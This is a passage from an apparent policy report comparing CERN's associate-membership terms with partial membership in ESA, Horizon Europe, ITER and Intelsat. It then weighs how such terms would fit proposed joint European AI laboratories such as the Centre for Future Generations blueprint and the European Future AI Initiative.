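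Even so, Ukraine has reached its ceiling three years in a row. Its fee is about a million francs, so CERN's spending on a fairly small group of people is enough to reach the ceiling. CERN had 19 Ukrainian staff, fellows, trainees and other paid or partly paid associates in 2019, and it may have taken on more since the invasion. If CERN kept to the position that Lara described in March 2024, Ukrainian firms lost the chance of new orders during the war because CERN was already spending enough on Ukrainian scientists. The rules did not require this, since CERN chooses the corrective measures.

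In July 2024 CERN included Ukraine among the countries eligible for limited tendering, although an associate should leave that list when it reaches its ceiling. CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria* for the period from June 2024 also lists Ukraine, but not Pakistan, as poorly balanced. CERN may have relented, Ukraine may have dropped back below its ceiling, or Ukraine's entry may simply not have been updated.

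### What happened to the five applicants of 2010

Cyprus, Israel, Serbia, Slovenia and Türkiye had applied for full membership by June 2010. CERN then applied the same new rules to all five, so their different results give some idea of what affects the outcome of an application.

| Applicant | Entered associate status | Became a Member State | 2025 contribution (million CHF) | Users, end of 2024 | Return on supplies, 2019–2022 |
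|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2011 | 2014 | 28.9 | 75 | 0.21 |
| Serbia | 2012 | 2019 | 3.6 | 42 | 0.43 |
| Slovenia | 2017 | 2025 | 3.2 | 29 | 0.83 |
| Türkiye | 2015 | Withdrew its application | 5.0 | 151 | 1.17 |
| Cyprus | 2016 | Chose regular associate status | 1.1 | 12 | 0.44 |

Only Israel became a member within the two to five years that CERN expects the pre-stage to last. Serbia took about seven years and Slovenia eight.

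Slovenia applied in 2009, and the Council found in December 2010 that it met the criteria, but it did not enter the pre-stage to membership until July 2017. Its physicists had been active at CERN since before independence in 1991 and had worked on ATLAS for decades, so a lack of scientific involvement can't explain the delay.

When the Council finally admitted Slovenia, the country owed a special contribution of 4.147 million francs, 1.25 times its theoretical annual contribution, according to CERN Council's *Council Resolution for the Admission of the Republic of Slovenia* (2024). CERN accepted 20% of the sum in kind, as work on the software that controls its industrial equipment, and required the rest in cash.

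If Türkiye pays 10% of the full rate, the same ratio implies that membership would have cost it about 50 million francs in 2025, plus a special contribution of about 62 million. Because its economy is so large, Türkiye has a much stronger financial reason than Slovenia to remain an associate.

Israel pays almost six times as much as Türkiye but has half as many users, and its firms had the lowest coefficient of any country in 2019–2022. By the rough rule, both countries' firms sold CERN supplies worth about 1.2 million francs a year. Israel also had only three nationals on CERN's staff at the end of 2019, almost six years after it gained access to permanent posts. Its gains from full membership have been mostly political. It has a vote, and one of its physicists has been President of the Council.

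The 2022 fact-finding team concluded that Cyprus fell short because its particle physics community was too small and needed more funding. The process was also slow. According to the CERN Council's resolution, Cyprus signed its pre-stage agreement in October 2012, but the agreement took effect only in April 2016, and the team's report did not reach the Council until June 2023.

The user numbers support the team's judgement. Cypriot institutes had 14 users at the end of 2023 and 12 a year later. Slovenia, also a small country, had more than twice as many when it became a member, and all the other associates at the time had at least 21. Full membership would have raised Cyprus's fee without increasing its number of physicists.

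Four months after the team reported, the Council created the route from the pre-stage to regular associate status. The timing suggests the Council had Cyprus in mind. The alternatives were to admit a country that was not ready, keep it in a temporary status indefinitely or tell it to leave, and all would have been worse for both sides.

Cyprus will hold the new status only once the agreement takes effect and the country joins the protocol on CERN's privileges and immunities. On 9 July 2026 the Cypriot parliament approved two ratification bills by 48 votes to none, as Νεοφύτου reported. Presumably one bill was for the agreement and the other for the protocol. The vote allowed the change to go ahead but did not complete it. It is unclear whether the agreement has since taken effect, and if it has not, Cyprus is still in the pre-stage.

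Five countries are too few to prove much, and they differ in many ways besides the size of their physics communities. But a large community was clearly not enough for full membership, since Türkiye has at least twice as many users as any of the other four and is still an associate. Slovenia became a full member despite having only 29 users, because its government was willing to pay the full rate and its physicists had enough of a role at CERN to make that worthwhile.

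### Ireland's case to its taxpayers

Ireland applied in November 2023 and became an associate member on 22 October 2025. According to RTÉ's *Ireland signs associate membership agreement to join CERN*, membership was expected to cost about €1.9 million a year for an initial five years, or €9.5 million in total.

The Irish government argued for membership by citing jobs, training and contracts. Membership would let Irish citizens apply for staff posts and fellowships at CERN and train in fields that Irish industry needs, such as electronics, photonics and software. Irish firms could bid for contracts, and because much of CERN's equipment requires new technology, the work might lead to products for medicine, space or energy (Government of Ireland's *Minister Lawless signs Associate Membership Agreement on behalf of Ireland*). The science minister, James Lawless, also presented membership as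 a long-term commitment to Ireland's physicists.

The government did not mention the ceiling or the lack of a vote in its announcement. The ceiling matters more to Irish firms. The combined value of jobs and contracts should not exceed Ireland's fee, which is 1.77 million francs for 2026. If Ireland follows the pattern of Latvia and Estonia, firms will have the most room under the ceiling in the first few years, before many Irish people have found posts. Limited tendering also gives firms a temporary advantage, so they have good reason to bid early.

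The promise of new opportunities for researchers also needs qualifying, because Irish institutes could evidently take part in the experiments without associate status. University College Dublin has worked on CMS and a smaller LHC experiment, LHCb, since the early 2000s. Trinity College Dublin had recently joined CMS, and Munster Technological University joined ATLAS as a technical associate in December 2024.

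Irish institutes had only four CERN users at the end of 2023 and 11 a year later. With 11 users, Ireland's fee comes to about 160,000 Swiss francs per user, close to the average for full members, which also get a vote. Ireland will get better value if the number of users keeps growing. The prospect of membership may already have encouraged universities to expand their work.

The Irish government's strongest argument is the training of scientists and engineers, because it has worked for other small associates. Contracts could also bring in some money, but a sceptical taxpayer should assume that they will return only a small part of the fee.

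### How much can the status take credit for?

Governments often count all their work with CERN as a benefit of associate membership, although much of it began earlier. Pakistani physicists and equipment played a part in the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, which CERN Courier treats as a high point of the country's work at CERN, but Pakistan didn't become an associate until 2015. India also made its contributions to the LHC before becoming an associate, under a cooperation agreement.

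Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the number of users at institutes in the associate countries rose by 8%, compared with 10% in South Korea and 14% in China, neither of which is an associate. One year is a short period, but these figures give no sign that associate status increases scientific participation.

Jobs are better evidence of how associate membership has worked. At the end of 2019, countries that were neither members nor associates had 4,353 users at CERN but only ten staff members. The seven associates had 792 users and 11 staff members. Relative to their number of users, the associates had about six times as many staff members and four times as many fellows as the outside countries. The difference was greatest for trainees, with 26 from the associates and six from all the outside countries.

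Some of these people might have worked at CERN anyway. One of the three Indians on the staff had arrived before 2007, a decade before India became an associate. But the gap is large enough that associate status probably accounts for much of it, since it makes a country's nationals eligible for these jobs.

There is also a fairly strong case that associate membership helps countries win contracts. CERN normally invites bids from member and associate countries, and the returns of India and Estonia rose after they joined, as one would expect while firms learn how to bid. But the amounts have been small, and the ceiling will keep them small for several countries.

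CERN published a study of its wider economic effects in June 2026. Firms' turnover rose by 14% on average and their employment by 13%, according to AlphaGalileo's *New study highlights CERN’s socio-economic contributions as a global research hub*. These averages do not show whether firms in associate countries gained as much, and the effect on the economy will be barely noticeable in a country whose firms win only a handful of orders a year.

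Some benefits of associate membership are not counted as jobs or contracts. Riga Technical University, for example, is working with CERN on the design of an accelerator for cancer therapy and on a feasibility study for treatment with helium beams. For Latvia, which had almost reached its ceiling in 2024, such cooperation is one of the few ways to get more out of the same fee.

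## Do other joint projects give partial contributors a vote?

Some joint projects do. CERN's associates pay little, can normally recover no more than they pay and have no vote, but other projects have combined these terms differently. Canada is not a member of the European Space Agency (ESA), but it votes on the ESA programmes it helps to fund. India contributes about a tenth of the construction cost of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, and has a full vote. In Intelsat, a satellite consortium that some proposals for a joint AI laboratory use as a model, votes were weighted by investment. The United Kingdom has no vote in Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, but it is better protected than a CERN associate against paying far more than it gets back.

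### Canada at the European Space Agency

Canada has worked with ESA under a series of agreements since 1979 and is its only cooperating state outside Europe. The current agreement (Government of Canada, 2019) runs until 1 January 2030. The Canadian Space Agency (2025) reports that the two sides completed a mid-term review in June 2025 and that both praised the results.

ESA pays for its basic activities from a General Budget and runs optional programmes that each state can choose to join. Canada pays half the rate of a member towards the basic activities, leaving out technology development. It negotiates its contribution to each optional programme separately. Its votes depend on what it is paying for:

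- In an optional programme, Canada votes on the parts it contributes to and helps approve the annual budget.
- In the basic activities, it votes on purchases that its money helps to fund. It may give an opinion on the General Budget but has no vote on it.
- It has no vote on ESA's regulations, its institutional framework or the rights and obligations of its members.

Canada's half rate is five times the minimum percentage for a CERN associate, but it doesn't give Canada a vote on the General Budget. Most of Canada's votes are in the optional programmes, where it can have the same rights and obligations as any other participating state.

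Canada has a weaker position than CERN's associates in one respect. It needs permission to attend restricted meetings of ESA's Council, whereas associates have a right to attend CERN's. However, the two organisations may not use "restricted" in quite the same way.

ESA promises Canada a "fair industrial return" on the basic activities it pays for. In optional programmes, ESA applies the same rules for distributing contracts to Canada as to the other participants. The agreement contains no ceiling like CERN's and does not define "fair" with a figure.

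Canadian organisations won 233 ESA-funded contracts worth about C$192 million between 2018 and 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and European Space Agency sign General Security of Information Agreement* (2026). The government also says companies typically earn three dollars in follow-on business for every dollar Canada invests. That figure measures later sales, some of which the companies might have made anyway, so it cannot be compared with the jobs and contracts that CERN counts towards its ceiling.

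Canada is at least willing to contribute a lot of money on these terms. In late 2025 it announced another €408 million for ESA programmes, according to SpaceQ's *Canada formalizes subscriptions to four new European Space Agency programs*. That is several times what all of CERN's associates combined pay in a year, although Canada will presumably spread the money over several years. The vote is probably not the main reason, since satellites have more obvious commercial uses than particle accelerators and the Canadian Space Agency expects at least 45 Canadian organisations to win contracts.

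The agreement also protects Canada's place in programmes already under way. Either side may end it with a year's notice, but the separate arrangements for each programme then continue on their own terms. Russian institutes had no such protection at CERN, where the Council ended the experiments' memoranda along with Russia's cooperation agreement.

### The United Kingdom in Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe awards research grants by competition, and countries outside the EU can take part by association. The United Kingdom has been associated since the 2024 funding round. Before that, British researchers could usually join Horizon projects but had to find their own funding, according to EUbusiness, a news service on EU affairs.

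Association gives the United Kingdom a place on the committees that oversee the programme, but no vote. The UK government's *Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes 2024 Minutes* (2024) list access to these committees among the benefits of association.

The EU and the United Kingdom deal with uneven returns by adjusting the payment. Suppose the United Kingdom contributes €2 billion for grants in a year:

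| British institutions win | Difference | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| €2.2 billion, two years running | 10% more | The United Kingdom automatically pays extra, because the excess is above 8% |
| €1.7 billion | 15% less | It may ask a joint committee to agree a remedy, because the shortfall is above 12% |
| €1.6 billion | 20% less | An automatic correction applies, because the shortfall is above 16% |

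The automatic correction for a shortfall covers only the rest of the EU's 2021–2027 budget period. The UK government's *Decision No1 Specialised Committee Participation Union Programmes adopting Protocol I and II* (2024) explains that the EU and the United Kingdom added it because British institutions had missed the first three years. A shortfall was a real risk because British participation fell significantly between 2015 and 2023, and the UK government saw signs of improvement only in 2024.

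CERN instead limits the jobs and contracts an associate can receive and leaves its contribution unchanged. Under Horizon's rules, Latvian firms could have continued to win orders in 2024, and Latvia would have paid more the following year. A finance ministry might not welcome an unexpected bill, but firms would know that a bid was worth the effort.

The rules on shortfalls would help India even more. It appears to recover less than half of its contribution to CERN, a far bigger gap than the 16% that triggers a correction for the United Kingdom. CERN's associate agreements contain no such rules.

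### India in ITER

ITER has seven members: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Europe pays almost half of the construction cost and the other six share the rest equally, according to Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*, so India's share is roughly 9%. India provides most of this as components that it orders through its national agency, so much of the money goes to Indian industry, as much of the US contribution to the LHC went to American industry.

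India's vote is worth most on the largest questions. Under the ITER Agreement, attached to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), the ITER Council must be unanimous to:

- appoint the Director-General
- set the total budget or change how the members share the cost
- admit a new member or cooperate with an outside country
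- recommend an amendment to the agreement

India can therefore block any of these decisions, just as Europe can. On most other matters, including the annual budget, the members try to reach consensus and, if they cannot, hold a vote weighted by contribution. The host, Euratom, must also agree to decisions on safety and licensing.

India has the same rights to ITER's technology as a member that pays five times as much. Whoever produces an invention for the project may own it, but the other members get a free and irrevocable licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, they can get a licence on terms at least as good as those the owner offers anyone else. A member that later leaves keeps its licences.

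However, India may have the right to use a design without learning how to manufacture it. The free licences for members' research do not cover trade secrets and know-how that a supplier already had. For those, the member concerned need only make its best efforts to sell a licence or the finished item. The agreement also does not require any member to transfer technology against its own export controls.

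Full membership also binds India more tightly than associate status at CERN does. The agreement lasts for 35 years, and no member could withdraw during the first ten. A member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction cost. A CERN associate can leave at the end of the financial year after it gives notice.

### How Intelsat weighted its votes

Intelsat began in August 1964 as a joint venture to build and run communications satellites. Each participant paid a fixed quota of the cost, then estimated at $200 million, and had votes equal to its quota. The UK government's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the original quotas. The United States had 61%, the United Kingdom 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Canada 3.75%. The other 14 countries each had less than 3%.

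The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. On important matters, such as budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, a proposal needed votes equal to the largest participant's share plus at least 12.5 percentage points. All the other participants together had only 39%, so nothing could pass without the United States. It could pass a proposal with the support of the United Kingdom and France, for instance, but not with France and West Germany, which together fell 0.3 points short.

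If the committee could not agree on certain urgent matters within 60 days, the extra support required fell to 8.5 points. The United Kingdom had 8.4 points, just too few to supply that support alone.

The treaty also protected the American majority as more countries joined. Newcomers would reduce everyone's quota proportionally, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17% in total. Even at that limit, the United States would have had 50.6%. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), the American company that held the US quota, also managed the whole system, which gave the United States a further advantage.

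Other countries accepted these terms as an interim arrangement. A new treaty, signed in 1971 and in force from February 1973, removed the American veto, as the Belgian Chamber of Representatives noted in a paper on the changes. The treaty also provided for a Director-General to take over management from Comsat after a transition of about six years.

Under the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), which is the text of that treaty, each participant's share of the investment followed its use of the satellites. Votes on the Board of Governors, which approved budgets and contracts, still depended on these shares, but no governor could cast more than 40%. A decision of substance could pass in two ways:

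1. At least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it.
2. All the governors except three supported it, whatever their shares.

A governor with 40% could block a proposal under the first route, but on a board of 20, any 17 governors could still adopt it under the second.

The treaty also created an Assembly of Parties in which every state had one vote. The Assembly dealt mainly with general policy and could often only make recommendations, but it decided on amendments and confirmed the Director-General. An amendment then needed ratification by two thirds of the states, if they also held two thirds of the investment, or by 85% of the states regardless of investment.

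Very small investors had a vote too. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces the accompanying Operating Agreement, which set a minimum share of 0.05%. Under the initial capital limit of $500 million, that was at most $250,000. A country with this share had the same vote in the Assembly as the United States and could join with others to choose a governor.

Intelsat sold a service, so it could offer its investors a financial return, which CERN cannot. It charged users for satellite capacity and, as far as revenue allowed, repaid the investors' capital and paid them a return on it. The board was to set the rate of return close to the cost of borrowing, with an allowance for risk. Because participants could expect this return, they had less need for contracts as compensation. In 1964 they had agreed to distribute contracts roughly by quota where bids were otherwise comparable. The 1971 treaty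 replaced that rule with open international tenders.

### Comparing the terms

The table shows the main terms for each contributor. Intelsat has two rows because its terms changed so much.

| Contributor | What it pays | What comes back | Is the return capped or guaranteed? | What it may vote on | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN associate | At least 10% of a full contribution, subject to a minimum | Fixed-term jobs and contracts | Capped at the contribution, with no guaranteed minimum | Nothing | CERN makes its results generally available |
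| Canada at ESA | Half the member rate for most basic activities, plus a share of chosen programmes | Contracts | "Fair" return on basic activities, and the same rules as other participants in optional programmes | Programmes it pays for, and some basic purchases | Not covered in the agreement, but Canada has the same access to information as members on its programmes |
| United Kingdom in Horizon Europe | An annual contribution | Research grants | Neither, but large differences can lead to a correction | Nothing | The institutions that win the grants |
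| India in ITER | About 9% of construction, mostly in kind | Work for its own industry, and licences | No cap, and guaranteed research licences | Everything, with a veto on major decisions | Whoever produces them, with licences for all members |
| Intelsat participant, 1964 | A fixed quota of the capital | Revenue and contracts | No cap, and contracts roughly by quota if bids are comparable | Everything, by quota | Investors own the satellites and may use inventions free of charge in the system |
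| Intelsat participant, from 1973 | Capital in proportion to use | Repayment of capital, plus compensation | Depends on revenue, with no national share of contracts | Board decisions by share, and one vote in the Assembly | Contractors own inventions, which participants may use free of charge in the system |

Intelsat gave a vote to countries with 0.05% of the investment, so a small payment does not rule one out. Whether a country gets a discount seems to matter more than how much it pays. Intelsat's small investors paid in full for the share they held, and India pays the same share of ITER as the United States or China. Canada gets a discount on the General Budget and cannot vote on it. CERN's associates get the largest discount and have no vote at all.

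The United Kingdom is the exception. Its payments are supposed to stay fairly close to what its researchers receive, but it has no vote because the EU reserves decisions on its programmes for its own members. Paying the full price may be necessary for a vote on the common budget, but it is not always enough.

Withholding the vote keeps control with the full members but can discourage countries that could contribute a great deal, as Sensenbrenner's objection to the LHC agreement showed.

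Votes on individual programmes suit an organisation whose work divides easily, as ESA's does. Canada can fund one satellite programme and not another. But all programmes share staff, facilities and rules, and Canada has no vote on the budget or regulations that govern them. This would be a greater problem at CERN, where almost every experiment depends on the same accelerators.

When votes are proportional to contributions, the largest contributor may control the project. The United States controlled Intelsat this way for more than eight years. The 40% voting limit was a reasonable solution, but it required the United States to accept less power than its investment would otherwise have given it. The United States may have accepted this more easily because the investment also earned money.

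Equal votes have the opposite problem, because governments that pay little can outvote or block those that pay most. CERN's Finance Committee guards against this by also counting contributions. ITER gives every member a veto on the largest decisions, so a single government can block an increase in the total budget even if the reactor cannot be finished without it. The ITER Agreement also has no procedure for expelling a member. CERN's members could vote to end cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia is a member of ITER and has a veto there.

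## Which plans for a joint AI laboratory include partial membership?

Plans for a joint AI laboratory often cite CERN, but they seldom discuss what a country would get for paying less than a full share. *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, covers this in the most detail. Its partial members would pay less, have no vote and take no part in the most sensitive work. A smaller laboratory, which seven European countries launched in December 2026, has not yet settled what each state will contribute.

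### Three meanings of "CERN for AI"

Some researchers use the phrase "CERN for AI" to mean a public laboratory where academics could work with very large computers and publish what they find. CAIRNE, a European network of AI research groups originally called CLAIRE, has campaigned for something like this since 2018.

European politicians more often mean an institution that would help Europe catch up with American AI companies. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, has proposed a CERN-like body to pool Europe's resources, and the Centre's blueprint builds on her idea.

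Others have in mind a single international project that would build the most advanced AI systems on behalf of many countries and might be the only organisation allowed to build them.

The choice affects what a country could expect from partial membership. If a laboratory publishes everything, outsiders can read the results for free, so a fee mainly buys jobs, contracts and computing time. A laboratory that competes with companies has products and revenue to share, but also reasons to keep some discoveries secret. If there were a single global project, outsiders would probably care most about how its members intended to use the systems, and a few jobs would do little to reassure them.

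### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the most centralised version, a Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and the countries that signed up would ban all other development of it. The members would fund the consortium together and share its benefits equitably. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside whether such a ban was politically feasible.

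Partial membership fits this plan badly because every signatory, however little it paid, would be fully bound by the ban on building advanced AI of its own. Even the smallest contributor would therefore have a strong claim to a say in what the consortium built. CERN's associate members, by contrast, remain free to build accelerators at home.

Also in 2023, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues compared four kinds of international institution for advanced AI. Two of them would carry out technical work:

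- An AI Safety Project, modelled on collaborations such as CERN and ITER, would give researchers large computers and access to advanced models so that they could study how to make AI safe. One risk was that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would develop advanced systems and spread access to them, especially in societies that would otherwise miss out. The difficulty was that it might also spread dangerous technology.

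The collaborative would have an outer group of countries that receive the technology without having paid for much of it, a kind of group that CERN lacks.

MacAskill and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2025 that Intelsat was a neglected alternative to CERN as a model. They reasoned that people would use advanced AI, like communications satellites, mainly for commercial purposes. Intelsat let a small investor buy a small vote, so a project modelled on it would have little need for a separate class of non-voting members.

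### A European laboratory with two classes of member

In their blueprint for the Centre, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose an institution that would strengthen Europe's economy and security from the start and could one day responsibly advance the most capable AI systems in the world. It would study how AI models work and how to make them reliable, build large models, develop applications and improve the hardware.

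The plan takes its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives programme directors unusual freedom to choose projects and assemble teams. Some programmes would fund groups at universities and companies across Europe, while others would employ teams at a secure central site. The membership design borrows more from CERN.

The first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area (which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. London, Zurich and Toronto are important centres of AI research, and all three countries could contribute substantial funds. Admitting them at the start would also show later applicants how the rules worked in practice. If all these countries joined, the laboratory would have 33 members.

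Other countries could become partial members. The table compares the two proposed classes with CERN's associates.

| | Full member | Partial member | CERN associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | "Substantially more" than a partial member | A contribution of unspecified size | At least 10% of a full contribution, subject to a minimum |
| Vote | Yes | No | No |
| Access to research | All levels, including the most secure | Lower-security work only | CERN's programmes, with results generally available |
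| Conditions | Criteria fixed in advance, perhaps with stricter standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law | Criteria fixed in advance | Five criteria, mostly about science and industry |
| Limit on jobs and contracts | None specified | None specified | Normally no more than the contribution |

Petropoulos and colleagues compare their classes with CERN's members, associates and Observers, but a partial member of the AI laboratory would be shut out of part of the research. CERN restricts an associate's voting rights and its access to jobs and contracts, while letting the associate's physicists work on the same experiments as everyone else.

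The membership chapter gives no percentage, minimum payment or formula, and does not describe how a partial member could become a full one. These omissions are understandable because the blueprint leaves many details to negotiation. But a finance ministry could not work out from the chapter what partial membership would cost, whereas CERN's formula gives at least a lower limit.

The lower class also seems to be meant for two different kinds of country. A close ally with a small budget might want to do secure work but be unable to pay the full price, while a richer country might be able to pay but lack the members' trust. With only two classes, the ally would have no access to secure research because it couldn't pay, even though letting its scientists in might pose no danger. CERN can avoid this problem because it has no secret research to protect.

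### What would a partial member's fee buy?

Partial members could use products that run on the laboratory's own computers and take part in non-sensitive foundational research. The value of these rights depends on what the laboratory gives to everyone else.

The Centre for Future Generations expects the laboratory to release its models in up to three ways as they become more dangerous:

1. At first it would make them public, so that small firms could build on them without paying for the original research.
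2. When that became too risky, it would license the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to approved firms in return for funding.
3. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them remotely.

While the laboratory was publishing its models, a partial member would have the same free access to them as a non-member. Its privileges could become more valuable later, but only if the laboratory gave member countries better access than ordinary customers. The blueprint would also let universities and firms from non-member countries join specific programmes under strict security rules, so a government would reasonably ask what more it would get for its fee.

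The best answer the blueprint suggests is early involvement. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that countries are more likely to adopt trustworthy AI if they helped develop it, and that visiting scientists and engineers take new techniques home. This argument is good for full members but weaker for partial members, because some of the most useful techniques would probably come from the secure programmes.

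Partial members' access would also depend on the laboratory's managers, who would place each programme in the upper or lower security class after a three-month trial period. A programme would typically last five to seven years. If AI research in general became more sensitive, the managers could put a growing share of new programmes in the upper class, and partial members would have no vote to oppose this.

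### Who would decide?

A board of political representatives, one from each participating country, would control the laboratory. The European Commission might also have a seat and break ties. The board would choose the executive director, set the terms of membership, oversee expansion and approve major decisions on scaling up and releasing models. Managers would run the laboratory day to day. Two boards of independent experts would advise the representatives and carry out audits.

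Only full members would have voting rights. It is less clear whether partial members could attend board meetings and speak, as associates can at many CERN Council meetings. The description of the board mentions "countries participating" without distinguishing between full and partial members.

Votes could depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The proposal doesn't specify how large the weighted part should be, but its size would matter a great deal. If half of the votes were shared equally among 33 countries and half followed investment, a country that supplied 20% of the money would have 11.5% of the votes, and one that supplied 1% would have 2%. If only a quarter followed investment, their shares would be about 7.3% and 2.5%.

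Weighting votes in this way would remove much of the financial case for a class without votes, because a country that paid little would have little power. Secrecy is probably a better reason for such a class. The board would have to decide whether to release dangerous models, and its members could hardly judge that without seeing sensitive information. But secrecy doesn't justify excluding partial members from every vote, since they could vote on the terms of their own membership without learning anything about a model.

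The blueprint would also give founders more power than countries that joined later, even though the later members would pay as full members. Strategic decisions, including changes to the expansion policy, could require a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders. With 33 founders and a two-thirds threshold, any 12 founders could block such a decision, however many countries had joined since. Petropoulos and colleagues want this rule to protect the laboratory's original mission.

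One proposal for making it easier to join is to give each applicant a "champion", an existing member that acts as its main contact. Singapore's Digital Economy Partnership Agreement works in a similar way. The laboratory's members would still vote on the application together.

The Centre for Future Generations' plan deals with misconduct more fully than the ITER Agreement does. Members could suspend a country's vote, restrict its access to sensitive technology or, after a serious breach such as passing that technology on without permission, expel it. Expulsion would be a limited remedy for that offence because the country would already have the technology, so the founders have good reason to be careful about whom they admit.

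### Money and legal form

The Centre estimated in 2024 that the laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. Its annual spending would therefore be roughly eight times what CERN's members and associates now contribute each year. Most of the money would come upfront from the EU budget, national governments and private partners. The laboratory could later earn more by licensing models and renting out spare computers.

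Unlike CERN, an AI laboratory might have income to divide among its members. The Centre says that selling access to the laboratory's most advanced models could bring in more than the programmes cost. It proposes new ways of sharing the benefits among member countries if that happens, but does not specify whether partial members would get a share. Countries considering partial membership would be wise to settle this before joining.

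Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the laboratory would also need dependable funding after the first three years. The Centre cites CERN as a model for this, but it misreads the CERN Convention as committing member states to pay for at least seven years. The Convention ruled out withdrawal only during the treaty's first seven years, which ended in 1961.

The Centre recommends setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a body under EU law in which public and private partners fund research together. It considers a new treaty organisation like CERN too slow. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys supercomputers for Europe, began operating ten months after it was proposed. A Joint Undertaking can also pay competitive salaries and distribute profits to its members if its board agrees.

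This choice has a drawback for countries outside the EU. CERN's members are all parties to the same treaty, but the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada would be joining a body that exists under EU law. The Centre wants them to be equal partners and cites Horizon Europe as an example of an inclusive approach. The United Kingdom has no vote in Horizon Europe, so its negotiators would need considerably better terms for it to be an equal partner.

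### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026, with the support of the European Commission. All except Luxembourg are Member States of CERN. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the seven countries plan an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing and engineering than universities can provide. They also hope it will keep AI researchers in Europe and lead to new companies.

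The first phase is to provide more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to contribute 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years. GPUs are the processors that developers mostly use to train AI, and about 11,400 of them running day and night would provide that many hours in a year.

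The laboratory is far smaller than the one the Centre had in mind. A billion euros is about 3% of the Centre's estimate for the first three years. If the billion does not already include the computing time, that time adds substantially to the total. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, it would be worth €200 million a year, compared with an average of €160 million a year from the private partners.

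Contributing computing time should suit governments, because they can use machines they already have and buy any new ones at home. But it makes contributions harder to compare, since an hour on an old processor is worth much less than an hour on a new one. The states will need a common measure if contributions are to determine votes.

The states have not yet agreed on how much each will commit, according to Paperjam's *IA*, although the laboratory is due to start work in 2027. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter as the expected date, which leaves little time to negotiate. The initiative already has an advisory committee, and Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, as a member.

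The founders intend to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or EDIC, a legal body for digital projects that several EU countries run together. The Commission has promised to speed up the approval process, according to the Élysée. The EU created this legal form in its 2022 decision on the Digital Decade policy programme, which gives some idea of what countries outside the first seven could get:

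- At least three EU countries must take part, and others may join later on fair and reasonable terms.
- Countries that contribute money or something else of value can have a vote. Countries that contribute nothing can only be observers.
- Countries outside the EU, international organisations and private bodies may take part if the consortium's statutes allow it, but the EU countries must together keep a majority of the votes.

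An EDIC can therefore have participants who are not full members, but its observers would be more like CERN's Observers than CERN's associmembers, since they need not pay a regular fee. A small contributor could be better off than an associate at CERN, because even a modest amount of computing time might earn it some kind of vote. The statutes will have to specify how much computing time is enough.

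Unlike CERN, the proposed laboratories could also admit companies. The Centre's blueprint would allow private firms to advise but not to vote. EFAI's founders may find it harder to refuse companies a vote, because companies are supplying most of the first billion. If AMD or Schwarz Digits got a vote and a small country became an observer, the laboratory would give more formal power to a supplier than to a government.

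The seven do not include the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Canada, which the Centre wanted as founders, or 20 of the EU's 27 countries. The terms for later entrants will therefore matter to many more governments than have signed up so far.

### CAIRNE's objection to the name

CAIRNE argues that the EU initiatives officials and journalists have called a "CERN for AI" lack the features that made CERN succeed. From its early days as CLAIRE, the network itself planned a central facility where researchers from all over Europe could meet and work, with computers on the scale of those at the largest technology companies.

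The Centre for Future Generations made a related criticism of the EU's AI Factories, a programme that gives start-ups and academics access to supercomputers. It put the limit on computing investment at €400 million per factory, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips at the time, when OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. The factories also had no common research strategy, and their governance was not designed for very powerful systems.

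EFAI partly meets these objections. It is to have a dedicated laboratory with its own research programme, and its promised computing time is equivalent to running more than twice as many processors as in the Centre's example of a factory. But that time will come from public computing infrastructure in the participating countries. If the laboratory has to spread its work over several national machines, it will lack a central shared instrument like CERN's, which gives physicists a reason to go there and governments a reason to keep funding it.

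Spreading the machines across countries gives smaller contributors one advantage. A country with a good supercomputer can offer time on it while keeping the machine at home, so it has something to bargain with from the start.

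## Would CERN's terms work in an AI consortium?

CERN's terms for associates would suit an open AI research laboratory fairly well, but not a closed project to build the most capable AI systems. CERN publishes its results, so a country that pays little and has no vote still gets most of the benefit of the research. In a closed AI project, the same country might not get to use the best models, and it would have no vote on decisions that could harm it.

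### The argument for copying CERN

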